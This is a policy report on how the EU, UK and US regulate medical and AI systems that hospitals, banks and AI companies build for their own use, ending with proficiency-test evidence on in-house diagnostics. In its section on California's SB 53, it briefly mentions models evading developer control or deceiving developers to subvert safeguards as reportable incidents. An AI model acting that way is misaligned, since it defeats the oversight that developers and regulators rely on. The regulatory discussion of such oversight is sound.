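### The Commission's plan to loosen the conditions

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, would relax both device regulations. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not do a formal impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for targeted simplification.

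The proposal would remove the condition that no equivalent product exists for in-house diagnostics, because the Commission considers these tests important in public health emergencies. EU lawmakers had already postponed this condition for diagnostics until the end of 2030, so it would be removed before it took effect.

The condition would still apply to all other devices, including the triage agent, but a hospital that learned of a suitable commercial product could keep making and using its own device for up to ten years. This fixed limit would replace MDCG's open-ended advice. It would be very generous for software, since a hospital that built an agent in 2026 would probably replace it several times in that period.

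The proposal would also let a hospital transfer a device to another health institution when public health, patient safety or a patient's health justifies it. Both institutions would have to keep the device traceable, and the receiving one would have to report any incident to the one that made it. A second hospital using the same agent could find faults that the first had missed, and the builder would hear about them. But the new rule would not require these reports to go to a regulator. It also does not specifically require the receiving hospital to validate the agent again on its own patients, who may differ from those of the hospital that built it.

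A hospital would also no longer have to describe its manufacturing facility and process, though it would still need enough documentation to show that its device meets the safety requirements. Regulators would keep their right to inspect.

The main supporters are the people who make and use in-house tests. BioMed Alliance welcomes the changes for diagnostics in *Healthcare professionals share views as negotiations on MDR & IVDR Revision continue* (2026). It argues that in-house tests serve patients with rare diseases and fill gaps that companies leave, and that the current rules place a heavy burden on laboratories. The European federation of laboratory medicine (EFLM) urges lawmakers to adopt the changes to Article 5(5). According to the *EFLM position statement on the proposed 2025/0404(COD) IVDR Amendment of Article 5.5*, Europe has lost thousands of diagnostic tests in the move to the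 current regulation. That figure covers the whole regulation, including commercial tests that companies withdrew, so it doesn't show how many tests were lost because of the in-house conditions.

*MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), from the device companies' trade association MedTech Europe, accepts lighter paperwork for hospitals but asks lawmakers to restore the equivalence condition for diagnostics. The association argues that a CE-marked test has been through a full assessment that an in-house test has not. It also fears that companies will stop investing in approved tests if laboratories can use their own cheaper ones, and that commercial laboratories could outsource manufacturing and avoid the rules that other manufacturers must follow.

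The worry about commercial laboratories is reasonable and resembles the FDA's complaint about American laboratories that sell tests nationwide. The argument about assessment is weaker than it sounds. Under Europe's older rules, makers certified nearly all AI pathology products themselves. The Commission's proposal would also reduce outside review of low- and medium-risk commercial devices. Notified bodies would examine the technical file of only one representative product, a change MedTech Europe strongly supports.

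Both sides are asking for lighter checks on their own products than on other people's. BioMed Alliance wants fewer burdens on in-house tests but objects to unlimited certificates for high-risk commercial devices and to easier reliance on evidence from similar products. Each side may be sincere and does know its own products best, but lawmakers shouldn't treat either as a neutral judge of in-house validation.

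The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Pharma Deutschland welcomed the vote in *MDR-Reform*, praising improvements to the classification rules, fees and the way device law fits with the EU AI Act. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, but they also see more device files than most critics do.

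After the committee's vote, Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that their negotiations could start around the end of the year. Until the new rules take effect, a hospital has to meet the existing conditions.

### Britain's exemption by guidance

The exemption in British law is narrower than the one British hospitals use. Regulation 33 of the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 exempts only in vitro diagnostics and their accessories. To qualify, a health institution must use them on its own premises or in the immediate vicinity, and may not transfer them to another legal entity.

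The regulations do not exempt other devices, including software. In guidance updated on 20 January 2026, the regulator, the MHRA, acknowledges this gap but tells hospitals to treat the exemption as covering all medical devices, provided they observe the same limits on use and transfer and follow its good-practice guidelines. The agency describes this as long-standing practice and plans to put it into law later.

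The triage agent's British exemption therefore depends on the regulator's policy, much as laboratory-developed tests once depended on the FDA's enforcement discretion. A British hospital runs little risk of enforcement while the MHRA keeps its policy. The hospital's legal position would be less secure if the policy changed, or if an injured patient's lawyer argued in court that an agency can't create an exemption the regulations lack.

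In December 2025, MHRA set out the five core principles of the good-practice guidelines. A hospital should maintain a quality management system, make its devices traceable, meet the essential requirements, keep technical documentation and monitor performance. The agency "encouraged" hospitals to check for suitable products before making their own, which is much weaker than the EU's requirement for a written justification. A British hospital could build the triage agent simply because it preferred to, even if a good commercial product existed.

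The British guidance goes further than Article 5(5) on openness with patients and on reporting. Hospitals should tell patients when a device has been made under the exemption, and should report safety concerns through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's public system for reporting problems with medicines and devices. A patient who knows the hospital made the agent is more likely to wonder whether it caused a delay, and so to complain.

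British hospitals can also use an outside company to help make a device, provided they keep sufficient responsibility and control. MHRA suggests auditing the company regularly and requiring it to announce relevant changes. The supplier of a general-purpose language model may not count as a subcontractor, and few hospitals could persuade a large AI company to accept an audit. A contract requiring advance notice of changes is more realistic and would let the hospital retest the agent before an update reached patients.

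Britain's hospital exemption, like the EU's, excludes devices that patients take home. The MHRA is considering whether to relax this limit and to allow transfers between legal entities. Northern Ireland follows separate guidance aligned with EU law.

### American hospitals and the FDA

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5(5). Whether a hospital needs the FDA's permission for its own software depends on whether the software is a device and whether the hospital is the kind of manufacturer that must go through review. Congress and the FDA have answered these questions only in part.

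In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, regardless of who writes it. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, and its purpose must be to support or give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

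In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets these criteria more generously than it did in 2022. The agency previously treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

This change helps hospitals that build tools to advise doctors, but it probably doesn't exempt the triage agent, which sends blood test orders to the laboratory instead of only recommending them. The nurse may also be unable to review the basis for the urgency level, since a language model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its answer, and an emergency leaves little time to check. The hospital would have a stronger case for exemption if it removed the agent's permission to order tests and showed the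 nurse which triage rule applied.

Even if the agent is a device, the hospital can argue that it does not have to submit the agent for review. US federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA, and so from notifying it before marketing, if they make devices solely for their own practice. The FDA's guidance on medical apps accepts that a doctor can share an app with colleagues in a group practice without becoming a manufacturer. However, the exemption mentions practitioners, not hospitals, and a large hospital with a software team is very different from a doctor with an app. The hospital could also argue that it never puts the agent into commercial distribution.

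In 2000 the FDA announced that it would hold hospitals to manufacturers' rules if they cleaned and reused single-use devices, even if only for their own patients. If the FDA tried to treat hospitals' software the same way, a hospital could now cite the 2025 ruling on laboratory-developed tests to argue against it.

Weissman reported that, in practice, most academic centres act as though they are exempt. This leaves an American hospital with fewer duties under device law than a European one. Because it has no exemption with conditions to meet, it doesn't have to look for an equivalent product, publish a declaration or keep a file for the regulator.

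### Is an in-house device "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if a third party, called a notified body, must assess the device.

An in-house device that meets the conditions of Article 5(5) does not need this outside assessment. On the plain wording, it is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), however much harm it could do. A commercial version of the same software usually would be. Oddly, the AI Act's extra duties then apply only to the version that already has an outside reviewer.

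Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies only if the product itself "is required to undergo" assessment by a notified body, and an in-house device is not. One could argue that it should also cover devices that would need a notified body if a company sold them. That would suit the Act's aim of protecting health, but the plain reading is the better one unless the Court of Justice decides otherwise.

The triage agent is still high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk whether or not a third party has to assess the product. There is an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but an agent that proposes how long a patient can wait is very unlikely to qualify.

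Two in-house tools in the same hospital can therefore have different legal status. The triage agent is high-risk because Annex III lists its use. An AI that reads pathology slides for cancer or predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate is normally not high-risk, although its mistakes could be just as serious.

The Commission's device proposal would affect commercial devices more than in-house ones. It would move both device regulations to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to devices covered by Article 6(1). The Commission would instead take those duties into account when it updated the safety requirements in device law. MedTech Europe wants it to do so within 12 months of the new regulation taking effect.

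The proposal could affect in-house devices indirectly, because they must meet the safety requirements in device law. If the Commission wrote new AI requirements for all devices, hospitals would have to follow them for their own tools, including the slide reader that the AI Act now leaves out. If it limited the requirements to devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1), in-house tools would again be left out. The triage agent would stay high-risk in either case, since the proposal does not change Annex III.

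## Rules for AI that an organisation builds for its own use

The EU AI Act classes the triage agent as high-risk because of its use, and it does the same for many in-house systems outside medicine. Suppose a bank builds an AI agent to help fill its own vacancies. The agent reads applications, emails candidates follow-up questions and draws up a shortlist. The Act applies even though the bank never sells the agent. It also covers systems that an organisation puts into service, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use".

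The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses the system. The bank is both, so it has to write instructions for the agent's users and then follow them. This double role weakens a safeguard, because the Act relies on deployers to tell providers about faults, and inside the bank that only means one department telling another.

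If the bank builds on a vendor's language model, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, added fines for breaking this rule. A bank or hospital may get more information and access from a large AI company by relying on this rule than by asking to audit it.

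### Builders that assess themselves

Outside medicine, the high-risk uses in Annex III include decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal, public authorities' decisions about who receives benefits, and scoring people's creditworthiness. For all of these, the provider assesses its own system. According to the preamble to the amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that may currently need a notified body.

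The Act calls self-assessment "internal control". The bank first confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then uses the agent's technical documentation to judge whether the agent satisfies the rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years in case the authorities ask for it.

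Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. The bank therefore decides what is good enough and states the result in instructions to its own staff. Technical standards should eventually make the requirement more precise, but they are late.

In-house builders assess their own systems, as does a company that sells hiring software, but only the seller then has to convince a buyer.

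The bank could not use the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling.

The European Commission's draft guidelines accept that emergency triage systems, such as the hospital's triage agent, may be medical devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). Under the 2026 amendments, a medical device that is also on the Annex III list follows the assessment procedure in device law. But device law requires no such procedure for an in-house device that qualifies for the hospital exemption. Read literally, the rules require the hospital to meet the AI Act's requirements but not to put the agent through any formal conformity assessment, even one the hospital carries out itself. Lawmakers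 probably did not intend this.

### What builders must register and report

Before first use, the provider must register itself and its high-risk system in an EU database, most of which is public. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use, so a benefits agency that builds its own tool must do both. A benefits agency, or a bank that scores borrowers, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the national authority.

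Builders that rely on the exception for low-risk systems must also register. The amendments kept this duty but removed the short summary of the builder's reasons from the database entry. Outsiders can still see which ground for the exception the builder chose, but only the authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The rules for reporting failures are less clear. A "serious incident" can be a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as discrimination against job applicants. Article 73 gives providers at most 15 days to report one to the national authority, or 10 days after a death. However, it applies to systems "placed on the Union market", and the bank never placed its agent on any market, so it could argue that it has no duty to report as a provider.

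The bank would still have to report as a deployer. Article 26 obliges deployers who identify a serious incident to inform the provider immediately and then the authority, so the bank would in effect inform itself first. This closes most of the gap, but only if somebody at the bank identifies the incident. Discrimination by a hiring agent is hard to see in individual cases and may only show up when someone compares rejection rates between groups.

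If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the amendments make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of that system, with exceptions for medical devices and some other areas. An AI company that built a hiring agent on its own model would therefore report serious incidents to the AI Office, and this rule applies whether or not the company placed the system on the market. The AI Office can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff.

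### When the duties start

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026 but postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The postponed uses include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need outside assessment, such as most commercial medical AI.

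The duties apply to systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that launched its hiring agent in November 2027 could run it for years without doing the self-assessment.

In-house agents change often, so it matters which changes count as significant. The Act's original preamble treats a significant change as much the same as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A bank that never made an initial assessment has nothing to compare the change with. Replacing the agent's language model would probably count as significant, but a long series of small changes to its instructions might not.

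### California and New York on the most capable models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act regulate companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Both laws cover models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law covers a hospital that adapts another company's model, because the hospital has not used that much computing power itself.

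Both laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York requires such summaries too. In both states they are due every three months only by default, although Kwon and Casper describe them as quarterly. A developer can specify another "reasonable schedule" in California, but in New York it has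 to request one and the regulator has to agree.

Neither state requires anyone outside the company to validate a model. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third-party assessors, which seems to allow a developer to use none.

California gives developers 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm. The exception, which matters most for internal AI agents, is when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

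Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 she signed extensive amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still sets a much shorter deadline than California does. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying that determination. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so developers' duties may grow without another vote by the legislature.

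Both laws could also become narrower. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its main definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, and the law does not apply where federal law overrides it. A law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state AI laws with a single federal one.

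The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any large developer. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Which internal systems do these laws miss?

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal AI systems escape oversight: the scope of the rules is unclear, assessments are tied to single moments, and regulators cannot know which systems exist. The laws themselves support much of this, but not all of it.

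SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover reviews of its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". This ambiguity is real, but it affects less than Kwon and Casper suggest when they treat it as critical, because the word appears only in the provision about those reviews. The duties to manage risks from internal use, send summaries and report incidents apply however little the developer uses the model. The public gets much less information, because a developer only has to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party.

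The scope problem is worse in Europe, where the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use. But under the same recital, the rules for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could claim that this exception covers an agent that helps its researchers. The authorities could answer that the research produces the company's next product, and no court has settled the matter.

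The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company can't use this exemption for an agent that speeds up its commercial work, which seems right because "sole purpose" is a narrow phrase.

Kwon and Casper give an example of how an assessment tied to a single moment can miss gradual change. A company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily throughout February. By March the system's abilities may have changed substantially, although no single change was large enough to meet the company's own criteria for disclosure.

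SB 53 is even weaker for a purely internal model than this example implies. A developer must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a transparency report, but that report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. The developer could completely rebuild an internal model without having to produce one. The only remaining disclosure is a periodic summary to the state, on a schedule the developer chooses.

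The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models handles change better. Signatories must update their safety report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gets access to more tools. This suits AI agents, since a new permission can matter more than new training. But the company judges whether the change is material, and it only has to produce the detailed report if it places the model on the market.

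**Systems that regulators cannot see.** Regulators often depend on a company to reveal that an internal AI system exists, whereas anyone can see a product on sale. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). But officials would need to know which developers to ask, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would only affect models that developers make available to others.

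New York's law partly fixes this by barring large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but contains nothing about models, so the regulator will know which companies to question but not which models to ask about. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

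The AI Act's database includes systems that organisations build for themselves. An AI company would have to register a tool that sorts its job applications, but not a research agent that helps to design its next model, because Annex III does not list such agents. The Act also requires deployers to tell job applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and applicants who know this can complain. The third gap is therefore much narrower for the bank's hiring agent than for an AI company's research agent.

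Employees may be the best remaining source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to California's attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no comparable protection.

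### The case against heavier rules

Researchers need to be able to try things that may not work. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly drawn line between research and use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. The line is hard to draw because an internal system often does real work while its developers are still improving it. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, but not research at companies.

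Frequent changes are another difficulty. If every change to an internal agent required a new assessment, staff would either stop making small improvements or start treating the assessment as a formality. A team that wanted to correct a dangerous instruction immediately would also have to wait. Kwon and Casper suggest alternatives, including continuous logs that a regulator can inspect and assessments triggered by a new capability or a new high-stakes use. Logs seem the better choice for most in-house agents because they let the team make a change before explaining it, but they are useful only if the regulator has people who can interpret them.

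Disclosing an internal model's abilities could help a competitor, and disclosing its weaknesses could help an attacker. California's legislators cited such risks when they exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, finding that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Confidential reports can still leak, and a government office that collects them from every leading developer would be an attractive target.

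This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against telling a regulator, because regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle secrets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

Vague rules can cost a lot without improving safety. Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because companies would have had to comply before the standards existed. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators could simply extend to internal systems the practices that developers already follow for external ones. That understates the cost, because they also say that internal systems have more permissions, change faster and are harder to separate from one another.

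There is also no record yet of whether these laws prevent harm. California's first public report on critical safety incidents is due by January 2027 and New York's is due a year later, but both will contain only anonymised totals. Until there is better evidence, the case for requiring outside approval of every internal model is weaker than the case for duties that take little work to meet, such as telling a regulator that a system exists and what it may do.

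### Who validates and who reports

| Law | Who validates | Who reports serious incidents, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in-house systems for hiring, benefits or credit | The builder | The builder, to the national authority | Immediately as deployer; at most 15 days if the provider's duty applies | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: an AI company's high-risk system built on its own model | The company, except for some biometric systems | The company, to the AI Office | At most 15 days | 2 December 2027 |
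| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk (unclear for purely internal use) | The developer | The developer, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

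## Blind comparisons of in-house and approved diagnostic tests

Most of these laws leave organisations to judge their own AI, so it matters how well organisations judge what they build. Medical laboratories have the longest record of validating their own tools. Outside bodies regularly check that record by sending the same samples to laboratories that use their own tests and to those that use approved ones.

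### How proficiency testing works

Americans call these checks proficiency testing, and Europeans usually call them external quality assessment. Participating laboratories get matching portions of a sample, such as slices of a tumour, and report their results without knowing the right answer. They can appeal against their marks. *The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing* (Laudus, Nijs and colleagues, 2022) advises organisers to choose samples as close as possible to real cases. Some samples have to be artificial, though, because real tissue from rare diseases is scarce.

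Participants use their usual tests, so the organiser can compare the scores of in-house and approved tests. But nobody assigns the tests at random. A hospital may be more likely to build its own test if it has a strong genetics department or if it cannot afford the approved kit. A difference in scores may therefore come from the laboratories rather than the tests.

### Three cancer genes

The most reassuring comparison comes from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories and runs proficiency tests. Kim, Bartley and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Laboratory Developed Tests and FDA Approved Assays*, pooled 6,897 answers from CAP's proficiency tests for BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. Doctors check for mutations in these three genes when choosing cancer drugs.

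| Gene | Samples | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF | 14 | 2,524 |
| EGFR | 11 | 2,216 |
| KRAS | 10 | 2,157 |

In-house tests and approved companion diagnostics were both more than 97% accurate across the three genes. For a few rare variants (changes in a gene's sequence), one type of test did better than the other, but neither was consistently better.

In an interview, *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable*, the authors disclosed that they all sat on CAP's molecular oncology committee or worked for CAP. CAP had reason to welcome a good result for the laboratories it accredits. Still, each sample had a known answer, which left little room for bias in scoring the results.

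A bigger problem is that laboratories had modified many of the "approved" tests after the FDA approved them. More than 60% of the laboratories using an approved kit had adapted it, for instance to accept other types of specimen, samples with fewer tumour cells or a different instrument. Such changes turn an approved kit into an in-house test, so Kim and colleagues were largely comparing laboratories' own tests with modified kits. Their results are good evidence that laboratories can build and modify tests well for three familiar genes, but weaker evidence about kits used exactly as approved.

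Likewise, if a hospital rewrote the instructions of a cleared triage agent, the regulator's review would no longer cover the agent the nurses use.

### The SPOT/Dx pilot

In a second comparison, laboratories had a harder task. Panitumumab, a drug for colorectal cancer that has spread, does not work if the tumour has certain mutations in the KRAS or NRAS gene. A test that misses such a mutation can lead a doctor to prescribe a useless drug and delay a better one. The FDA had approved a companion diagnostic for this decision, Illumina's Praxis Extended RAS Panel, but many laboratories used their own sequencing tests.

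A working group called SPOT/Dx organised a pilot study with 21 volunteer laboratories. Its scientists engineered human cells to carry the mutations and preserved them in formalin and wax, as a hospital preserves tumours. These "wet" samples tested a laboratory's whole process, while the "dry" samples were computer files that tested only the software that interprets sequencing data. The study used 36 variants, each present in either 5% or 15% of the copies of the gene in a sample.

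*Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance for Oncology Therapeutics* (2022) gives results for the 19 laboratories that analysed both kinds of sample. Seven of them (37%) reported every variant correctly, three (16%) made one to four errors, and nine (47%) made five or more. Most of the errors were missed mutations, which would put a patient on the wrong drug.

A companion white paper by members of the pilot's steering committee, *Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021), described the results more favorably. It reported that about two-thirds of the laboratories performed comparably to the approved test, counting those that came close to its accuracy as well as those that made no mistakes. Some people involved were still alarmed. "I'm not sure who to trust", said one doctor, who had always assumed that a negative report meant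 no mutation.

The laboratories had particular trouble with multi-letter variants, in which two or three neighbouring letters of the gene change together. They missed these in both wet and dry samples. Dry samples involve no tissue or chemistry, so at least some of the fault had to lie in the software or in how staff used it. The pilot's technical leaders suspected that some laboratories were running outdated programs, but a common cause was hard to find because laboratories customise this software heavily. This is probably the pilot's most relevant finding for in-house AI, because the weak part of an otherwise well-run test was software that the laboratory had set up and checked itself.

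The pilot could not show that the approved kit would have done better in the same laboratories, because none of them used it. The organisers compared the laboratories' results with the kit's specifications. The only laboratory known to be supported by the kit's maker, Illumina, was the company's own, which tested the samples beforehand. Twenty-one ordinary laboratories using the kit might also have made mistakes.

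### Why the same data produced two headlines

CAP had helped to run the pilot but did not like the conclusions people were drawing from it. Its molecular oncology committee regraded the answers as it would in an ordinary proficiency test, adjusting for what it considered confounding conditions. *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing* (Zehir, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) compares the new figures with results from CAP's own programme.

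| | Single-letter variants found | Multi-letter variants found |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT/Dx pilot, re-analysed | 96.8% (716 of 740) | 81.1% (129 of 159) |
| CAP's programme, 2019–2022 | 97.2% (2,671 of 2,748) | 91.8% (1,853 of 2,019) |

In 2022 alone, laboratories in CAP's programme found 97.3% of five multi-letter variants. The full title of the re-analysis announces "excellent laboratory performance".

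The technical paper reports that nearly half the laboratories in the pilot made at least five errors, while the re-analysis of the same pilot reports excellent performance. Much of the difference arises because the technical paper counts laboratories and the re-analysis counts answers.

The re-analysed laboratories found 845 of 899 variants of both kinds, or 94%. If each laboratory had to find 36 variants and had an independent 94% chance of finding each one, about 11% of laboratories would find all 36 and about 6% would make five or more errors. In the pilot, the proportions of laboratories with no errors and with at least five were both much higher. The comparison is rough because the two papers defined errors differently, but it suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain laboratories. Software problems would be expected to produce this pattern, since a program that cannot handle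 neighbouring changes will miss them in sample after sample.

*The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma* reports a similar contrast for the same two genes. In the first round, 32 of 88 centres failed, although the error rate for individual results was only 1.3% with one common method and 3% with another. Nine of the 32 had missed the deadline, and the other 23 had made at least one mistake in ten samples.

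A patient's tumour goes to only one laboratory, so the count of laboratories is the more useful figure for patients. Similarly, if a hundred hospitals built in-house triage agents that were right 94% of the time on average, patients would still need to know whether their local hospital's agent was one of the bad ones. Patients usually can't find this out about laboratories, because individual results stay confidential. In the SPOT/Dx pilot, even the steering committee did not learn which results came from which laboratory.

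The two sides also disagree about whether the pilot was fair. In a commentary, Harada and Mackinnon (2024) argue that it underestimated the laboratories because many variants were present at close to the lowest levels the tests could detect. Zehir and colleagues add that some of the multi-letter variants were so rare that nobody had ever seen them in a patient.

The pilot's leaders replied that they had marked a laboratory wrong only for variants above the detection limit that the laboratory itself had stated, and that they had taken the variants from the list that the approved kit covers. One participant in a meeting about the results cited studies in which, for many of the mutations that guide treatment, 10% to 15% of clinical samples had the mutation in only 5% to 10% of gene copies. Multi-letter changes also occur in patients. *Precision cancer genome testing needs proficiency testing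 involving all stakeholders* describes a Japanese pilot that used material from five real cancer patients. Most of the 15 laboratories found the important variants but had trouble with two KRAS changes that lay close together.

Both sides had something to gain. Amgen, which makes panitumumab, and Illumina, which makes the kit, had proposed the kit as the standard for comparison, and a poor result for in-house tests could help sell it. An Illumina vice-president co-wrote the white paper with people from insurers, universities and a patient group. CAP accredits the laboratories whose competence was in doubt. Its re-analysis appeared in February 2024, three months before the FDA issued its rule on laboratories' own tests. Some of the more than 6,500 comments on the proposed rule had questioned the evidence on whether such tests were safe.

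CAP is probably right that the pilot makes everyday testing look worse than it is. Multi-letter variants made up 18% of the re-analysed results but are much less common in patients. Zehir and colleagues also warn against using a small study of two genes to change policy for all cancer gene testing. The warning is fair, but it applies just as much to CAP's own reassuring study of three genes.

### Staining tumour tissue

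Approved tests have a clearer advantage in immunohistochemistry, a method of staining tissue. Laboratory staff put an antibody on a thin slice of tumour, where it attaches to a particular protein and makes it visible under a microscope. A pathologist then judges how much of the protein is there. With an approved test, the manufacturer sets the procedure. With an in-house test, the laboratory usually buys the antibody and works out how much to dilute it and how to treat the tissue first.

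NordiQC, a programme at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, has tested laboratories' stains since 2003. It sends laboratories unstained slides to stain and return, and experts grade the results as optimal, good, borderline or poor. The first two grades count as a pass. *Proficiency testing in immunohistochemistry* (Vyberg and Nielsen, 2015) describes the programme's first twelve years and more than 30,000 slides. The experts failed about 20% of the breast cancer slides and 30% of the general ones. In about nine out of ten failures, the stain was too weak or missing.

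The laboratories submitted stains they used for diagnosis, so they must mostly have thought them good enough. Vyberg and Nielsen explain that a bad stain often passes a laboratory's own validation because staff check it on unsuitable tissue or don't know what the right pattern looks like. A hospital team that chooses its own test cases for an AI agent could make both mistakes.

Newer rounds compare in-house and approved assays. NordiQC's *PD-L1 TPS/CPS Run C15* (2024), *Run C16* (2024), *Run C17* (2025) and *Run C18* (2025) cover tests for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide who should receive certain immunotherapy drugs. *HER2 run B39* (2025) and *HER2 run B40* (2025) cover tests for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment.

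| Round | Approved assays that passed | In-house assays that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PD-L1, C15 | 91% | 77% |
| PD-L1, C16 | 93% | 82% |
| PD-L1, C17 | 80% | 71% |
| PD-L1, C18 | 98% | 91% |
| HER2, B39 | 95% | 75% |
| HER2, B40 | 94% (most-used assays only) | 82% |

Approved assays did better every time, by 7 to 20 percentage points. The gap for PD-L1 shrank from round to round, but the samples also changed, and both groups did badly in C17, so this may not be a real trend. The in-house groups can be small. In B39, for example, 351 slides came from approved assays and 67 from in-house ones.

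Approved assays again did better in NordiQC's *HER2 run B41* (2026), though results from different assays agreed only moderately on tumours with low levels of HER2. That year, NordiQC also tested 83 laboratories on FOLR1, a protein that guides treatment for ovarian cancer. Every slide from the approved assay passed on the machines it was meant for, compared with 71% for the most common type of in-house assay and 33% for ready-to-use antibodies whose makers did not claim that they could guide treatment.

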